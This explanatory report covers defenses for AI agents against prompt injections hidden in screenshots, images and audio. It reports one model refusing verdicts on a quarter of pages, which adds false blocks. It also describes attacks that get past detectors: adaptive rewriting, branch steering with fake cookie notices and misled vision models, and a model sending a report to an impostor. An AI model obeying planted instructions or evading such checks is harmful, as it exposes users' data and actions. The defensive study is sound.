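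*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026), a pilot study, tested a filter that combined checks of the text, the manner of speaking and the model's response. Removing the text check increased the attacks' success the most. That result supports keeping a transcript scan in an audio defense, but it doesn't show how often the scan would catch a planted instruction, such as a request to forward email.

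A speech recognizer may also skip a quiet second voice or a foreign sentence that the agent's model understands.

### False alarms over a whole task

A false-alarm rate that looks low for one image can be troublesome for an agent that takes many screenshots. If a scanner flags a share *p* of harmless images and a task produces *n* of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

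If a scanner wrongly flags 1% of harmless screenshots, the chance that all 50 screenshots in a harmless task pass is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. About 39% of such tasks therefore trigger at least one false alarm. The table applies the formula to other rates.

| False-alarm rate per screenshot | Harmless tasks with at least one alarm | Average alarms per task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 1% | 39% | 0.5 |
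| 5% | 92% | 2.5 |
| 14% | over 99.9% | 7 |

Suppose a task involves about 50 screenshots and a scanner wrongly flags 1% of them. If every false alarm stopped the task, the scanner would stop more than a third of legitimate tasks. If each alarm instead prompted a question, the user would have to answer one for every two tasks on average. Keeping false alarms below 5% of tasks would require a rate of about one in a thousand screenshots.

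The formula assumes that alarms are independent, but alarms on real screenshots are not. An agent may stay on one page for ten steps, and if the scanner flags that page once, it will probably flag it all ten times. Alarms then affect fewer tasks, but each affected task gets several. If all 50 screenshots in a task were identical, only 1% of tasks would raise an alarm.

Long documents have the same problem, because a filter divides them into parts. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that a combination of detectors that flagged 2.48% of harmless comments would flag 15.5% of harmless pages, which averaged 6.7 comments each.

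Attacks are rare compared with harmless screenshots, so most of a scanner's alarms can be false even if it catches most attacks. Suppose one screenshot in 10,000 contains an attack, and a scanner catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless screenshots. In a million screenshots, it would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A user who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one without reading it.

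### Why ordinary screens trigger alarms

Screens are full of ordinary instructions, and a filter can mistake many of them for attacks because attackers also want agents to click, sign in and ignore things. Examples include "click to continue" buttons, password prompts on login pages, and installer warnings against closing the window. A security email may include the line, "If you did not request this code, ignore this message."

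A filter can avoid most of these false alarms by looking only for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, as Prompt Guard does, but it will then miss attacks that look like normal interface text, such as a false notice that the session has expired. SnapGuard's broader patterns catch more attacks, but they can also flag harmless pages that contain the same kinds of request.

*BrowseSafe++* avoided OCR errors by giving models the exact text of web pages to scan for attacks. Each malicious page had a harmless counterpart with the same buttons and help text. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall scores of the general-purpose models but flagged 14% to 15% of the harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% of them, but judging from its scores, it caught about 80% of the attacks on HTML pages, compared with about 97% for Astra.

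Claude Fable 5.1 refused to give a verdict on 25% to 30% of the pages. It raised false alarms on 6.5% of the harmless HTML pages it judged. If a host also blocked pages when the model refused, the false alarm rate would rise to 23.6%.

Training on the paired pages helped. *BrowseSafe++* trained a small text detector to score the malicious version of each page above the harmless version, so it could not succeed just by flagging pages with buttons. It flagged 1.35% of harmless HTML pages, but 7.4% when the same pages were in Markdown, a simpler text format. OCR output has no HTML tags, so the higher figure may better predict such a detector's false-alarm rate on screenshots. Even at 1.35%, about half of all harmless tasks with 50 independent pages would raise at least one false alarm.

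### Time and cost for every screenshot

SnapGuard took 1.81 seconds per image, of which Tesseract OCR and the image inversion took 1.79. For 50 screenshots, that adds about a minute and a half to the task. DeepSeek-OCR took an average of 78.7 seconds per image, so 50 screenshots would take more than an hour.

Multimodal extractors were not worth the extra time in this test. SnapGuard took about 16 seconds per image when Qwen3-VL or GPT-4o replaced Tesseract, and its F1 score rose only from 0.75 to 0.76. Du and colleagues cite research in which delays of more than four seconds made agents noticeably worse to use.

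A host can reduce the delay from scanning by scanning a screenshot while the agent's model processes it. The host holds the model's next tool call until the scan finishes. If the scanner finds an attack, the host has to discard the model's reply and remove the image from the conversation, or the image may influence later steps.

Text filters vary much more in price than in accuracy. *BrowseSafe++* reports that scanning 1,000 pages costs about $0.18 with its small detector on a rented graphics processor and $18.95 to $180.61 with the leading general-purpose models. These figures do not include the cost of OCR.

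### Caching and scanning only changed regions

Agents often take several screenshots of nearly the same screen, so a host can save work by reusing earlier scan results. The simplest way is to store a digital fingerprint of each scanned image with its verdict, then look up that verdict when an identical image arrives. If 20 of 50 screenshots were exact repeats, this would save about 36 seconds with SnapGuard. It would also stop a harmless screen from raising another alarm after the user had approved it.

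Reusing a verdict only when an image's fingerprint matches exactly is safe as long as the host discards old verdicts when it updates the OCR software or the filter. But even a clock advancing by a minute changes the fingerprint and prevents a match. A host could accept near matches instead, but then an attacker could change a small part of an approved screen and the host would still apply the old verdict. That change could be an added sentence in small type, which may cover less than 1% of the pixels.

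Scanning only the changed regions is a safer way to handle the clock. The host compares each screenshot with the previous one and runs OCR on the parts that differ. If a menu opens over a tenth of the screen, the OCR has far less to process. But scrolling moves almost everything, so the host would have to scan most of the page again.

The main risk of scanning only the changed regions of a screen is that an instruction may be split over time. If half of a sentence is already on the screen and the other half appears later, the changed region contains only the second half, but the model receives the whole sentence. To avoid this, the host can keep the text it extracted from the unchanged regions, insert the new text in the right place, and run the filter on the full page. This preserves most of the time saving, because OCR takes most of the processing time when the classifier is small. The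 host also has to treat even slight pixel differences as changes, since faint text may alter a region too little for an ordinary comparison to detect.

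## Can a detector inspect images and sound directly?

A detector can examine a picture or recording directly instead of extracting its words, so it may catch attacks that contain no words. It can classify the content, examine the vectors a model computes from it, or alter it and check whether the model's answer changes. In recent tests with screenshots, the best of the trained classifiers caught about 93% of attacks and flagged 6% of harmless pages. Those figures are for a fixed set of attacks, and a closely related text detector usually failed to stop attackers who could revise their instructions and try again.

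### Harmful pictures and planted instructions

Many image-screening models check for violence, nudity or hate symbols. A printed request for an assistant to email a customer's order history contains none of these, so such a model would let it through even when working as designed.

Jailbreak detectors come closer but are built to catch a different kind of attack. *HiddenDetect* (2025) monitors a multimodal model's vectors for signs of refusal, which tend to appear when a request is unsafe. A prompt injection that makes an ordinary request, such as sending an email, may produce none. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) compared several detectors on jailbreaks and prompt injections. When the attacks were in text, HiddenDetect caught 83% of the jailbreaks but only 30% of the injections. When they were in images, it caught 9% of the injections and none of the jailbreaks, so its focus on jailbreaks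 doesn't explain all of its misses.

### Classifiers trained on screenshots

The screenshot detector in *BrowseSafe++* started as an open multimodal model with 0.8 billion parameters. The researchers added a final layer that outputs a single score instead of text. The detector receives a screenshot of the full page and a fixed instruction, but not the user's task or the page's code. Software makes a 512-by-512-pixel thumbnail of the screenshot and also cuts it into overlapping strips 1,536 pixels high. The model scores each image, and the highest score becomes the page's score, so a small injection on a long page doesn't get averaged away. If the page's score is above a threshold, the detector reports an attack.

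Like the text detector described earlier, it learned from pairs of pages with and without an injection, 29,500 in all. For each pair, training tries to minimize

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\ell(s^+,1)+\ell(s^-,0)\right]+\frac{1}{2}\log\left(1+e^{\,0.5-s^++s^-}\right)$$

Here *s⁺* and *s⁻* are the scores of the page with and without the injection, and *ℓ* is a standard penalty for misclassifying a page. The last term shrinks as the gap between the two scores grows.

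The researchers tested the detector on 9,175 other pairs and compared it with four general-purpose models, which received the screenshots with a written detection policy. The table shows the false-alarm rates and the detection rates calculated from the reported accuracy.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless screenshots flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained screenshot detector | 93% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 28% |
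| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 23% | 12% |

The trained detector was also fast, taking a median of 0.18 seconds per page, or about 9 seconds for a task with 50 screenshots. Prompting a large model can take much longer, such as the 14.5 seconds per screenshot that Du and colleagues measured for GPT-4o. But even a false-alarm rate of 6% would produce about three false alarms in a harmless task with 50 screenshots.

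Most of the injections came from real websites that a deployed browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026, which makes the test more realistic than one with invented attacks. However, the researchers found the injections with a language-model classifier and 25 text patterns, then rendered the pages as screenshots. That search would probably miss instructions that appeared only in a picture. The 93% therefore measures how well the detector recognizes text on a web page, and it may not apply to perturbations or picture puzzles.

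Perturbations are harder to detect. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu and colleagues tested image detectors on 2,022 malicious images, including 500 screenshots with computed changes to the pixels. Some detectors had moderate to high accuracy when the changes were visible, but they largely failed when the changes were imperceptible.

A detector can also use a simple statistic instead of a neural network. The texture check that Du and colleagues built into SnapGuard measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, then calculates the variance of those values across the screenshot:

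$$\phi=\text{mean}(g^2)-\text{mean}(g)^2$$

Here *g* is the size of the brightness change at a pixel. The researchers found that malicious content tends to make a screenshot's texture more uniform, which lowers *φ*. They calibrated the alarm threshold on harmless screenshots so that only a chosen share would fall below it. A low *φ* doesn't reveal what the image is meant to make the agent do, and an ordinary page with a lot of blank space might also have a low value.

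### Detection from a model's internal vectors

If planted instructions change a model's vectors in a recognizable way, a detector can raise an alarm before the model writes a reply.

SALLIE, the detector that Azov and colleagues built, takes the vector at the last position of the input from each of several layers. It compares these vectors with stored ones from about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples, including both text and images. In each layer, it finds the *k* most similar examples and calculates what share of them are malicious. The final score is the average over the chosen layers:

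$$\bar p=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\frac{m_l}{k}$$

Here *L* is the set of layers and *mₗ* is the number of malicious neighbors in layer *l*. If *k* is 5 and the detector finds four malicious neighbors in half the layers and two in the other half, the score is 0.6. The detector raises an alarm if the score reaches the threshold.

The table shows results for prompt injections in images. The first three rows are SALLIE with different open models, and the last two are commercial models that the researchers prompted for a verdict.

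| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SALLIE with Phi-3.5 | 100% | 11% |
| SALLIE with Gemma 3 | 68% | 0% |
| SALLIE with SmolVLM2 | 41% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 77% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | 0% |

The researchers had set SALLIE's thresholds to keep false alarms at or below 0.1% on separate data. With Phi-3.5, the rate on the test images was about a hundred times that limit. The choice of thresholds can also make a detector look better than it would in real use. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of text detectors, sets its thresholds on the same harmless data it uses for testing. It acknowledges that this favors the detectors, because anyone deploying one would have to choose the threshold in advance.

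SALLIE's results also varied by type of attack. With Gemma 3, it missed 1% of the attacks from VPI-Bench but missed all 140 images that the researchers made by rendering malicious prompts as text.

The choice of harmless images may have made the task easier. They came from collections designed to test how well models answer questions about pictures, while the attacks included pop-ups and pictures of text, so a detector could score well partly by recognizing the kind of picture.

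*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) reports a similar problem in a small experiment. The researchers added banners with malicious instructions to screenshots and trained a simple classifier on the vectors of an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A randomly chosen screenshot with a banner scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 99.8% of the time. They then kept the banner's position, font and color but changed its contents. The table shows how often the malicious banner scored higher than each replacement. A figure of 50% would mean the classifier couldn't tell them apart.

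| Replacement | Malicious banner scored higher |
|---|---|
| Gibberish of the same length | 49% |
| A harmless instruction | 72% |
| A colored rectangle without text | 99% |

The classifier had apparently learned to recognize text on a banner rather than malicious instructions, although the 72% suggests that the text's meaning may have had some influence. Such a detector might flag every cookie notice. The test used only 20 browsing tasks, and the plausible range for the gibberish comparison is 33% to 65%, so the results don't prove that the meaning had no effect.

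The paired pages in *BrowseSafe++* rule out differences in topic and layout, but they don't fully solve this problem because the harmless page in each pair has nothing in place of the injected text. Replacing the injection with harmless text of the same length and style would be a stricter test.

Internal detection takes relatively little computation if the host already runs the model. SALLIE needs one pass through the model, which doesn't have to generate a reply. Comparing image vectors took 0.5 to 2 seconds, depending on the model, excluding the time to encode the image. Compressing the vectors cut the comparison time for Gemma 3 from about 1 second to less than 0.05 seconds.

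The host must have access to the model's internals, so a host that uses Claude or GPT would have to run a small open model as a separate detector. Azov and colleagues did not test this setup. The detector would examine the open model's vectors, which may not reflect what the agent's model extracts from the image.

### Weakening or exposing a perturbation

A host can also alter an image or recording before the model receives it. Recompression discards fine detail, added noise changes many values slightly, and regeneration uses a generative model to redraw the image. Any of these might weaken an attack that depends on exact values. These changes require no training on attacks and no decision about whether the content is malicious, but they affect every harmless image too.

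Adding noise helps only if the attack is fragile, because the noise's effects on the model mostly cancel out and so don't reverse the perturbation's effect. Regenerating the image with a generative model can remove more of the perturbation, but that model might also redraw a digit in an account number incorrectly.

None of these methods removes a plainly written instruction unless it makes the text unreadable, and an agent needs to read the legitimate text on a screenshot.

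The host can instead use alterations to detect attacks. JailGuard, an earlier method, makes several altered versions of an input, has the model answer each one, and compares the answers. If they differ by more than a set amount, JailGuard reports an attack. In tests by Azov and colleagues, it caught 56% of prompt injections in images and flagged 13% of harmless images. For each input, it generated eight replies and took about 12.9 seconds, which would add nearly 11 minutes to a task with 50 screenshots. The host would also have to prevent the eight replies from triggering real tool calls.

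Readable instructions may account for many of JailGuard's misses. If an instruction stays legible in all eight versions and the model obeys it every time, the answers will agree and JailGuard will not raise an alarm. The method is better suited to perturbations that stop working when the input is altered.

The evidence that detectors can inspect sound directly is weaker. The screenshot detectors and SALLIE don't accept audio. Chen and colleagues tried to detect their own echo-like perturbations by altering the clips, but the results were barely better than chance.

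Attackers can also prepare for an alteration, as the tests with a laptop speaker showed. An attacker who knows that a host recompresses images could presumably prepare for that too.

### Scanning the image that the model receives

Shrinking an image can reveal hidden words, so even a perfect detector could miss an attack if it examined only the original. The detector must receive the same resized image as the agent's model, pixel for pixel.

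Defenses at this step date back to work on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues proposed a defense against image-scaling attacks that they say prevents every variant, including attacks that adapt to it. According to *Preventing image scaling attacks on machine learning*, an article from the German research institute BIFOLD, the team identified a few scaling algorithms that withstand the attacks and developed a way to reconstruct altered images.

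The earlier example with the letter T shows how a different algorithm can help. If the software averaged all 16 pixels in each block instead of keeping one, one black pixel among 15 white ones would produce a very pale gray, about 239 on the scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so the letter would be faint in the small image. To darken it, the attacker would have to blacken more pixels, which would also make the letter easier to see in the original.

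Experts disagree on how far a developer should rely on a safer scaling algorithm. Trail of Bits doesn't consider looking for the least vulnerable algorithm a robust defense, partly because the attacks aren't limited to the three common methods it studied. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* reports that most existing scaling defenses are ineffective when an attacker also exploits weaknesses in the model that receives the image. A safer algorithm can keep a hidden picture from appearing, but it doesn't make the model resistant to perturbations.

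Software can also look for signs of a scaling attack in the original image. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) report reliable detection of attacks that changed the entire scaled image, even when the attacker adapted, and strong results for attacks that changed only small parts of it. But such a detector looks only for scaling attacks, so it would miss an instruction that was readable at every size.

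The host should resize the image once, scan the result and send that same version to the model. The resized image has to stay within the provider's size limit, or the provider may shrink it again. Cropping or converting colors after the scan can also make the image the model receives differ from the one that was scanned.

A detector's own software may alter the image too. The detector in *BrowseSafe++* works with a thumbnail and strips, which may differ in resolution from what the agent's model receives. As a result, only the detector or only the model could be able to read faint or very small text. A detector that uses the agent model's own vectors avoids this problem if they come from the same pass that produces the agent's reply.

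### Attacks that adapt to the detector

Most of these detection rates come from attacks that researchers prepared without testing them against the detector. A real attacker may be able to try several versions. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that a defense can withstand fixed attacks and still fail against an attacker who adapts.

*BrowseSafe++* tested this with its text detector, which is closely related to its screenshot detector. The detector checked each web page before an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite read it, and if it found an injection, the agent received a notice that the page was blocked. When an attack failed, language models analyzed the agent's behavior and rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks.

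| Result | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeded | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack succeeded within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack succeeded within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Attack changed data or settings within 64 attempts | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Agent completed harmless tasks | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, so an ordinary test would have made it look highly effective. It did slow attacks, raising the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17. That could matter if each failure risks exposing the attacker, but an attacker who can test privately on a copy of the system loses little.

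The choice of model made a larger difference than the detector. The adapted attacks succeeded in 30.7% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 without any detector, compared with 84.2% against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with the detector. A developer might gain more from changing the agent's model than from adding this detector.

The experiment did not include the screenshot detector, and the program could change only the injected text, not individual pixels. An attacker who can alter an image has more ways to influence the detector, but the altered image must still get the agent to follow the instruction. Discouragingly, the rewritten pop-ups in the AdaptiveVPI benchmark usually succeeded against screenshot-only agents despite the defenses.

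The two studies described here don't show how well their internal detectors would work against an attacker who had tested images on them. Li and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of their experiment, and Azov and colleagues report results on fixed collections of attacks.

### When an image misleads the detector

A multimodal model that checks an image for instructions may follow them, just as a multimodal extractor can. The attacker could also tell the detector directly that the image is safe.

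Developers can reduce the risk by limiting what the detector can output. *BrowseSafe++* required its general-purpose detectors to return 0 or 1 with a short explanation. Its trained detectors output only a score, so they can't write out an attacker's message. A perturbation could still push the score below the threshold.

Separating the detector from tools limits the actions it can take. A detector with no access to email can't send the customer's order history to anyone, even if instructions in an image lead it to try. It also shouldn't receive private information that it doesn't need. But these measures don't stop it from wrongly approving the image, which may be all the attacker wants. The host then passes the image to the agent, which does have access to email.

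If the host forwards the detector's explanation to the agent, a misled detector could also repeat the attacker's instruction as text, and many models follow instructions in text more readily than instructions in images. The host can avoid this by using only the verdict and keeping the explanation in a log that the agent can't read.

A detector that uses the same model as the agent has the same weaknesses. If it uses a different model, an attack has to mislead both, but the two models may interpret the same image differently.

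An attacker can also benefit from triggering a detector. Someone who adds a suspicious sentence to a product photo could make the host withhold the page, which would prevent the agent from finishing a legitimate purchase. In the adaptive test, 14 of the 862 successful attacks on the protected agent worked even though the detector had blocked the page, and some of them aimed to disrupt the user's task.

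## What limits the damage when a scan misses an attack?

A host can limit the damage from an attack it doesn't recognize by restricting what reaches the agent and what the agent can do with it. The strictest systems hide untrusted images from the model that chooses the actions. In 2026 tests of agents that operate a screen, no attack succeeded against one such system, but it completed only about half to two thirds as many harmless tasks as an unprotected agent. False information that looks normal is harder to stop than a planted instruction.

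### Content-type allowlists

An allowlist specifies the types of content each tool may return, and the host withholds everything else. Many tools need to return only text. Of the 17 desktop actions in Anthropic's toolset, only the screenshot and the zoom have to return a picture, and a few characters of text are enough for the others. The host can refuse any picture returned by a key-press action, for example, unless the host itself attached a screenshot to the result.

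For order 4417, a text-only list would drop the screenshot and the PDF. The agent wouldn't receive the two instructions in the PDF, but it also wouldn't receive the delivery date, so it couldn't answer the user's question. The developer would have to allow PDFs from this tool or get the supplier to send the date as text.

The host has to check each file's real type and also apply its list of allowed file types to embedded resources and files downloaded from links. Even then, an attack can arrive in a file type the tool needs.

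Allowlists also make it more practical to fail closed, because most tools don't return images and would be unaffected if unscanned ones were withheld. The host can release a content block only if the tool is allowed to return that type and a scanner has inspected it. It would then withhold an encrypted archive, which the scanner can't read, and a voicemail that arrives while the speech recognizer is down.

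### Rebuilding files from permitted parts

The host can also copy the permitted parts of a file into a new one and discard the original. It might copy only the displayed values of a spreadsheet's visible cells, which leaves out comments, hidden sheets and macros. It would keep a photograph's pixels and drop the metadata.

If the host rebuilt the delivery notice from a picture of the page, it would remove the invisible request for the order history but keep the scanned slip asking for a new delivery address. A perturbation could also survive, because the new file would have the same pixels.

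The host removes all hidden text regardless of its wording, so rewording an instruction doesn't help the attacker. But the host also removes legitimate material, such as speaker notes that an agent may need to summarize a talk. The rebuilding program should run in isolation because it has to open the original file.

### A reading model without tools

Some tasks require an agent to use untrusted pictures. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted content. A reading model sees the content but has no tools.

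The reading model's answer could carry an instruction to the planning model, so the host has to restrict what the answer can contain. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests restrictions such as accepting only a number or a yes-or-no answer. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. A separate reading model examines each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly reported as an invoice and sent to accounting, but it can't make the agent open other files or email a stranger.

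### Example: a photographed invoice

Suppose an agent pays invoices that suppliers send as photographs. The reading model receives the photograph and must return three values:

```
amount     from $0.01 to $10,000.00
date       a day in the past year
supplier   one of 40 approved names
```

Ordinary software rejects the answer unless it is one of about 14.6 billion allowed answers, none of which is a sentence. The agent then pays the bank account listed for the supplier in the company's own records.

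The table shows what would happen if the reading model obeyed each instruction in the photograph.

| What the photograph tells the model to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Email the order history to a stranger | Stopped: the reading model has no email tool |
| Pay a company that isn't on the list | Stopped: the software rejects the name |
| Use a new bank account | Stopped: the answer has no field for one |
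| Add a message for the planning model | Stopped: the answer has no field for text |
| Report $9,240 instead of $1,240 | Gets through |
| Name a different approved supplier | Gets through |

The first four attacks fail whether the attacker uses visible words, a perturbation or a picture puzzle, because the software doesn't have to recognize the method. The false amount gets through because the software checks only the form of the answer, and $9,240 is a valid amount. A dishonest supplier could get the same result without manipulating the model, by printing $9,240 on the invoice.

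The host needs another source of information, such as the purchase order, to catch the false amount. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) sets two conditions for such a check. The expected value has to come from trusted sources through a component that never receives the value under test, and fixed software rather than a model has to compare the two. If the order is for $1,240, an attacker can cause a mismatch and delay the payment, but can't get $9,240 approved.

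Some bills, such as those for electricity, have no purchase order. If a company usually pays about $200 for electricity and accepts anything up to $300, an attacker could add about $100 to each bill. A lower limit would reduce the loss but send more genuine bills to a person for review.

### Tracking what came from an image or sound

A fixed format doesn't work for every task. A voicemail summary, for example, has to be free text. The host can mark that text as untrusted and restrict how the agent uses it. It might let the agent show the summary to the user but not take an email address from it.

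The mark has to pass to everything derived from the original, including transcripts, extracted values and saved files. Seip and colleagues keep it in each file's metadata, so a downloaded file is still marked as untrusted when the agent opens it many steps later.

*AgentKernel* (2026) compares two ways to apply the mark. Marking everything in a session after one untrusted item arrives misses nothing, but makes the agent nearly unusable. A desktop agent would be restricted as soon as it took its first screenshot. Marking items separately is more practical, but the host has to know which sources contributed to each item, and an attacker may be able to obscure those sources.

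Separate marks are especially unreliable if the agent's own model reads the picture, because the picture could then influence anything the model writes. If a separate model reads it, the untrusted content stays in particular values that ordinary software can track.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines a reading model with this kind of tracking. It also fixes a weakness in the two-model design. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) illustrates the weakness with a user who asks an agent to send Bob a document, when Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planning model never sees the notes, but an instruction in them can make the reading model return the attacker's address. The agent then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

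The two-model design protects control flow (the choice and order of steps) but not data flow (the movement of values between steps).

In CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program before it has seen any outside content. A program for the invoice might look like this:

```
photo    = get_attachment("invoice")
supplier = ask_reader("Who sent this?", photo, ApprovedSupplier)
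amount   = ask_reader("What is the total?", photo, Money)
pay(account_on_file(supplier), amount)
```

Nothing in the photograph can add a line to the program. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those records against a security policy. Here it would treat `supplier` and `amount` as untrusted because both came from the photograph. The policy for `pay` could require a matching purchase order or the user's approval.

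CaMeL has done very well against attacks on AgentDojo, but estimates of how many tasks it can complete differ. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the competing system that *SecureClaw* presents.

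Setup may account for some of the difference. CaMeL writes the code that handles a tool's output before it sees that output, so it needs to know the format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't specify the output format and that CaMeL needs it to perform reasonably well.

CaMeL's protection depends on its policy checks. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with one model and no policy checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became far less useful.

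The same paper examines the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions, a case CaMeL doesn't try to make safe. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack.

AgentDojo's standard attacks are text, so these results don't measure attacks through images. The separation should work the same way for images, since the planning model doesn't see text or images from tool results.

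### Applying the idea to a screen

An agent that operates a screen normally receives a screenshot before choosing each action. If the planning model doesn't receive the screenshots, its plan has to allow for what might appear. Policies are also harder to write, because a click at given coordinates could open a menu or delete a file.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the planning model writes the whole program in advance, with branches for different situations. A separate vision model finds buttons and answers questions such as whether a cookie notice is visible. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo.

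The researchers report that an agent using this design, known as CaMeL-CUA, completed 57% of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection. This counts a task as completed if any of five plans worked. With one plan per task, the figure was 28%.

CaMeL-CUA prevents an image from adding steps to the program, but an attacker can still influence which branch runs or where the agent clicks. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program already included a step to close cookie notices, so the vision model returned the location of the fake one, and the click took the agent to the attacker's site. In another, perturbations in an advertisement misled the vision model, and a second model that checked its answers did not catch the error.

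In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) attacked the same weakness. The agent was supposed to upvote a post, but content they planted on the page made the vision model return the location of another post's downvote button. The attack worked in four of five runs.

### Planning from a partly hidden screen

Two systems from October 2026 let the planning model see the trusted parts of the screen.

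SA-CUA, by Seip and colleagues, hides everything by default and reveals only the parts that its rules identify as trusted, such as toolbars and menus. Comments and advertisements stay hidden, along with any words, perturbations or icons in them. The planning model can use a reading model to extract a value from a hidden area, but has to verify the value before seeing it or using it in a consequential action. SA-CUA also blocks clicks in untrusted areas.

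Secure-CUA generates a new program for each action. The planning model receives the screen with untrusted areas masked, and specifies the questions for the reading model and how the program may use the answers. Another model then finds the button on the masked screen, so planted content can't redirect the click as it did in the downvote attack.

The table shows the percentage of harmless tasks that each kind of agent completed.

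| Test | Unprotected agent | CaMeL-CUA | Newer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-CUA with Qwen3.8-27B, 36 desktop tasks | 58.3 | 8.3 | 30.6 |
| SA-CUA with Qwen3.8-27B, 99 web tasks | 90.9 | 9.1 | 50.5 |
| SA-CUA with GPT-5.6-Luna, 36 desktop tasks | 58.3 | 8.3 | 38.9 |
| SA-CUA with GPT-5.6-Luna, 99 web tasks | 91.9 | 19.2 | 49.5 |
| Secure-CUA, average of three models, 400 web tasks | 55.1 | 13.2 | 53.6 |

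Secure-CUA's small loss of usefulness is encouraging, but the researchers wrote its trust labels by hand for four websites. They tested its usefulness without attacks and inferred its security from the design, assuming every label was right. Secure-CUA also took about three times as long as the unprotected agent.

Seip and colleagues tested SA-CUA against attacks on 185 tasks, and no attack succeeded. In 78 of these tasks, the attacker substituted a false value of the right type, such as a lookalike email address. An unprotected agent using Qwen fell for 43.6% of these substitutions in at least one of three runs.

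To provide this protection, SA-CUA hides a lot of harmless content. On 160 hand-labeled screens, it revealed no free text that an outsider could have written, but it hid 62% to 77% of the trusted items. For successful tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna, it used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

SA-CUA can't complete some tasks because no trustworthy source can confirm the information they require. If a user wants a laptop that meets a certain condition, the only evidence may be the seller's description. For some other tasks, the researchers chose to trust GitHub pages that outsiders can edit, because the agent had no better source. SA-CUA also doesn't prevent the agent from disclosing private information by mistake.

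A strong model may not need this protection. Seip and colleagues gave ten difficult attack tasks to Claude models with Anthropic's ordinary safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 twice sent a sales report to an impostor. Ten tasks are too few to show that Opus 5 is safe, but the results suggest that a developer could give up a lot of usefulness to stop attacks that rarely succeed against the best models.

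### Confirmation and habitual approval

When software can't verify a value or an action, the host can ask the user. Trail of Bits recommends that text in an image never start a sensitive tool call without explicit confirmation. In its calendar attack, automatic approval had removed that step. Claude can request several desktop actions at once, so Anthropic advises developers to ask the user before each consequential one.

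The objection to requiring human approval is that people get used to clicking "approve". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired users may approve unsafe actions, and that even careful users can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

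Anthropic published the study in support of a feature that replaces most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But these problems can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and reliable protection.

The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands but wrongly allowed the other 11%. It examines the action the agent is about to take, so it might stop an attack that an image scanner missed.

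People may review an agent's actions more carefully when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. But they may reject plans because they want a different approach, so this doesn't show that they would notice an attack.

The invoice agent could ask the user fewer questions by paying automatically when the photograph matches a purchase order. If 190 of 200 invoices matched, the user would have to review only ten, with the photograph and the order side by side. For the most dangerous actions, the host can block them without giving the user the option to approve. Anthropic's automatic mode, for example, has a rule against sending code or secrets to outside destinations, and a user who wants to send them has to leave that mode or run the command themselves.
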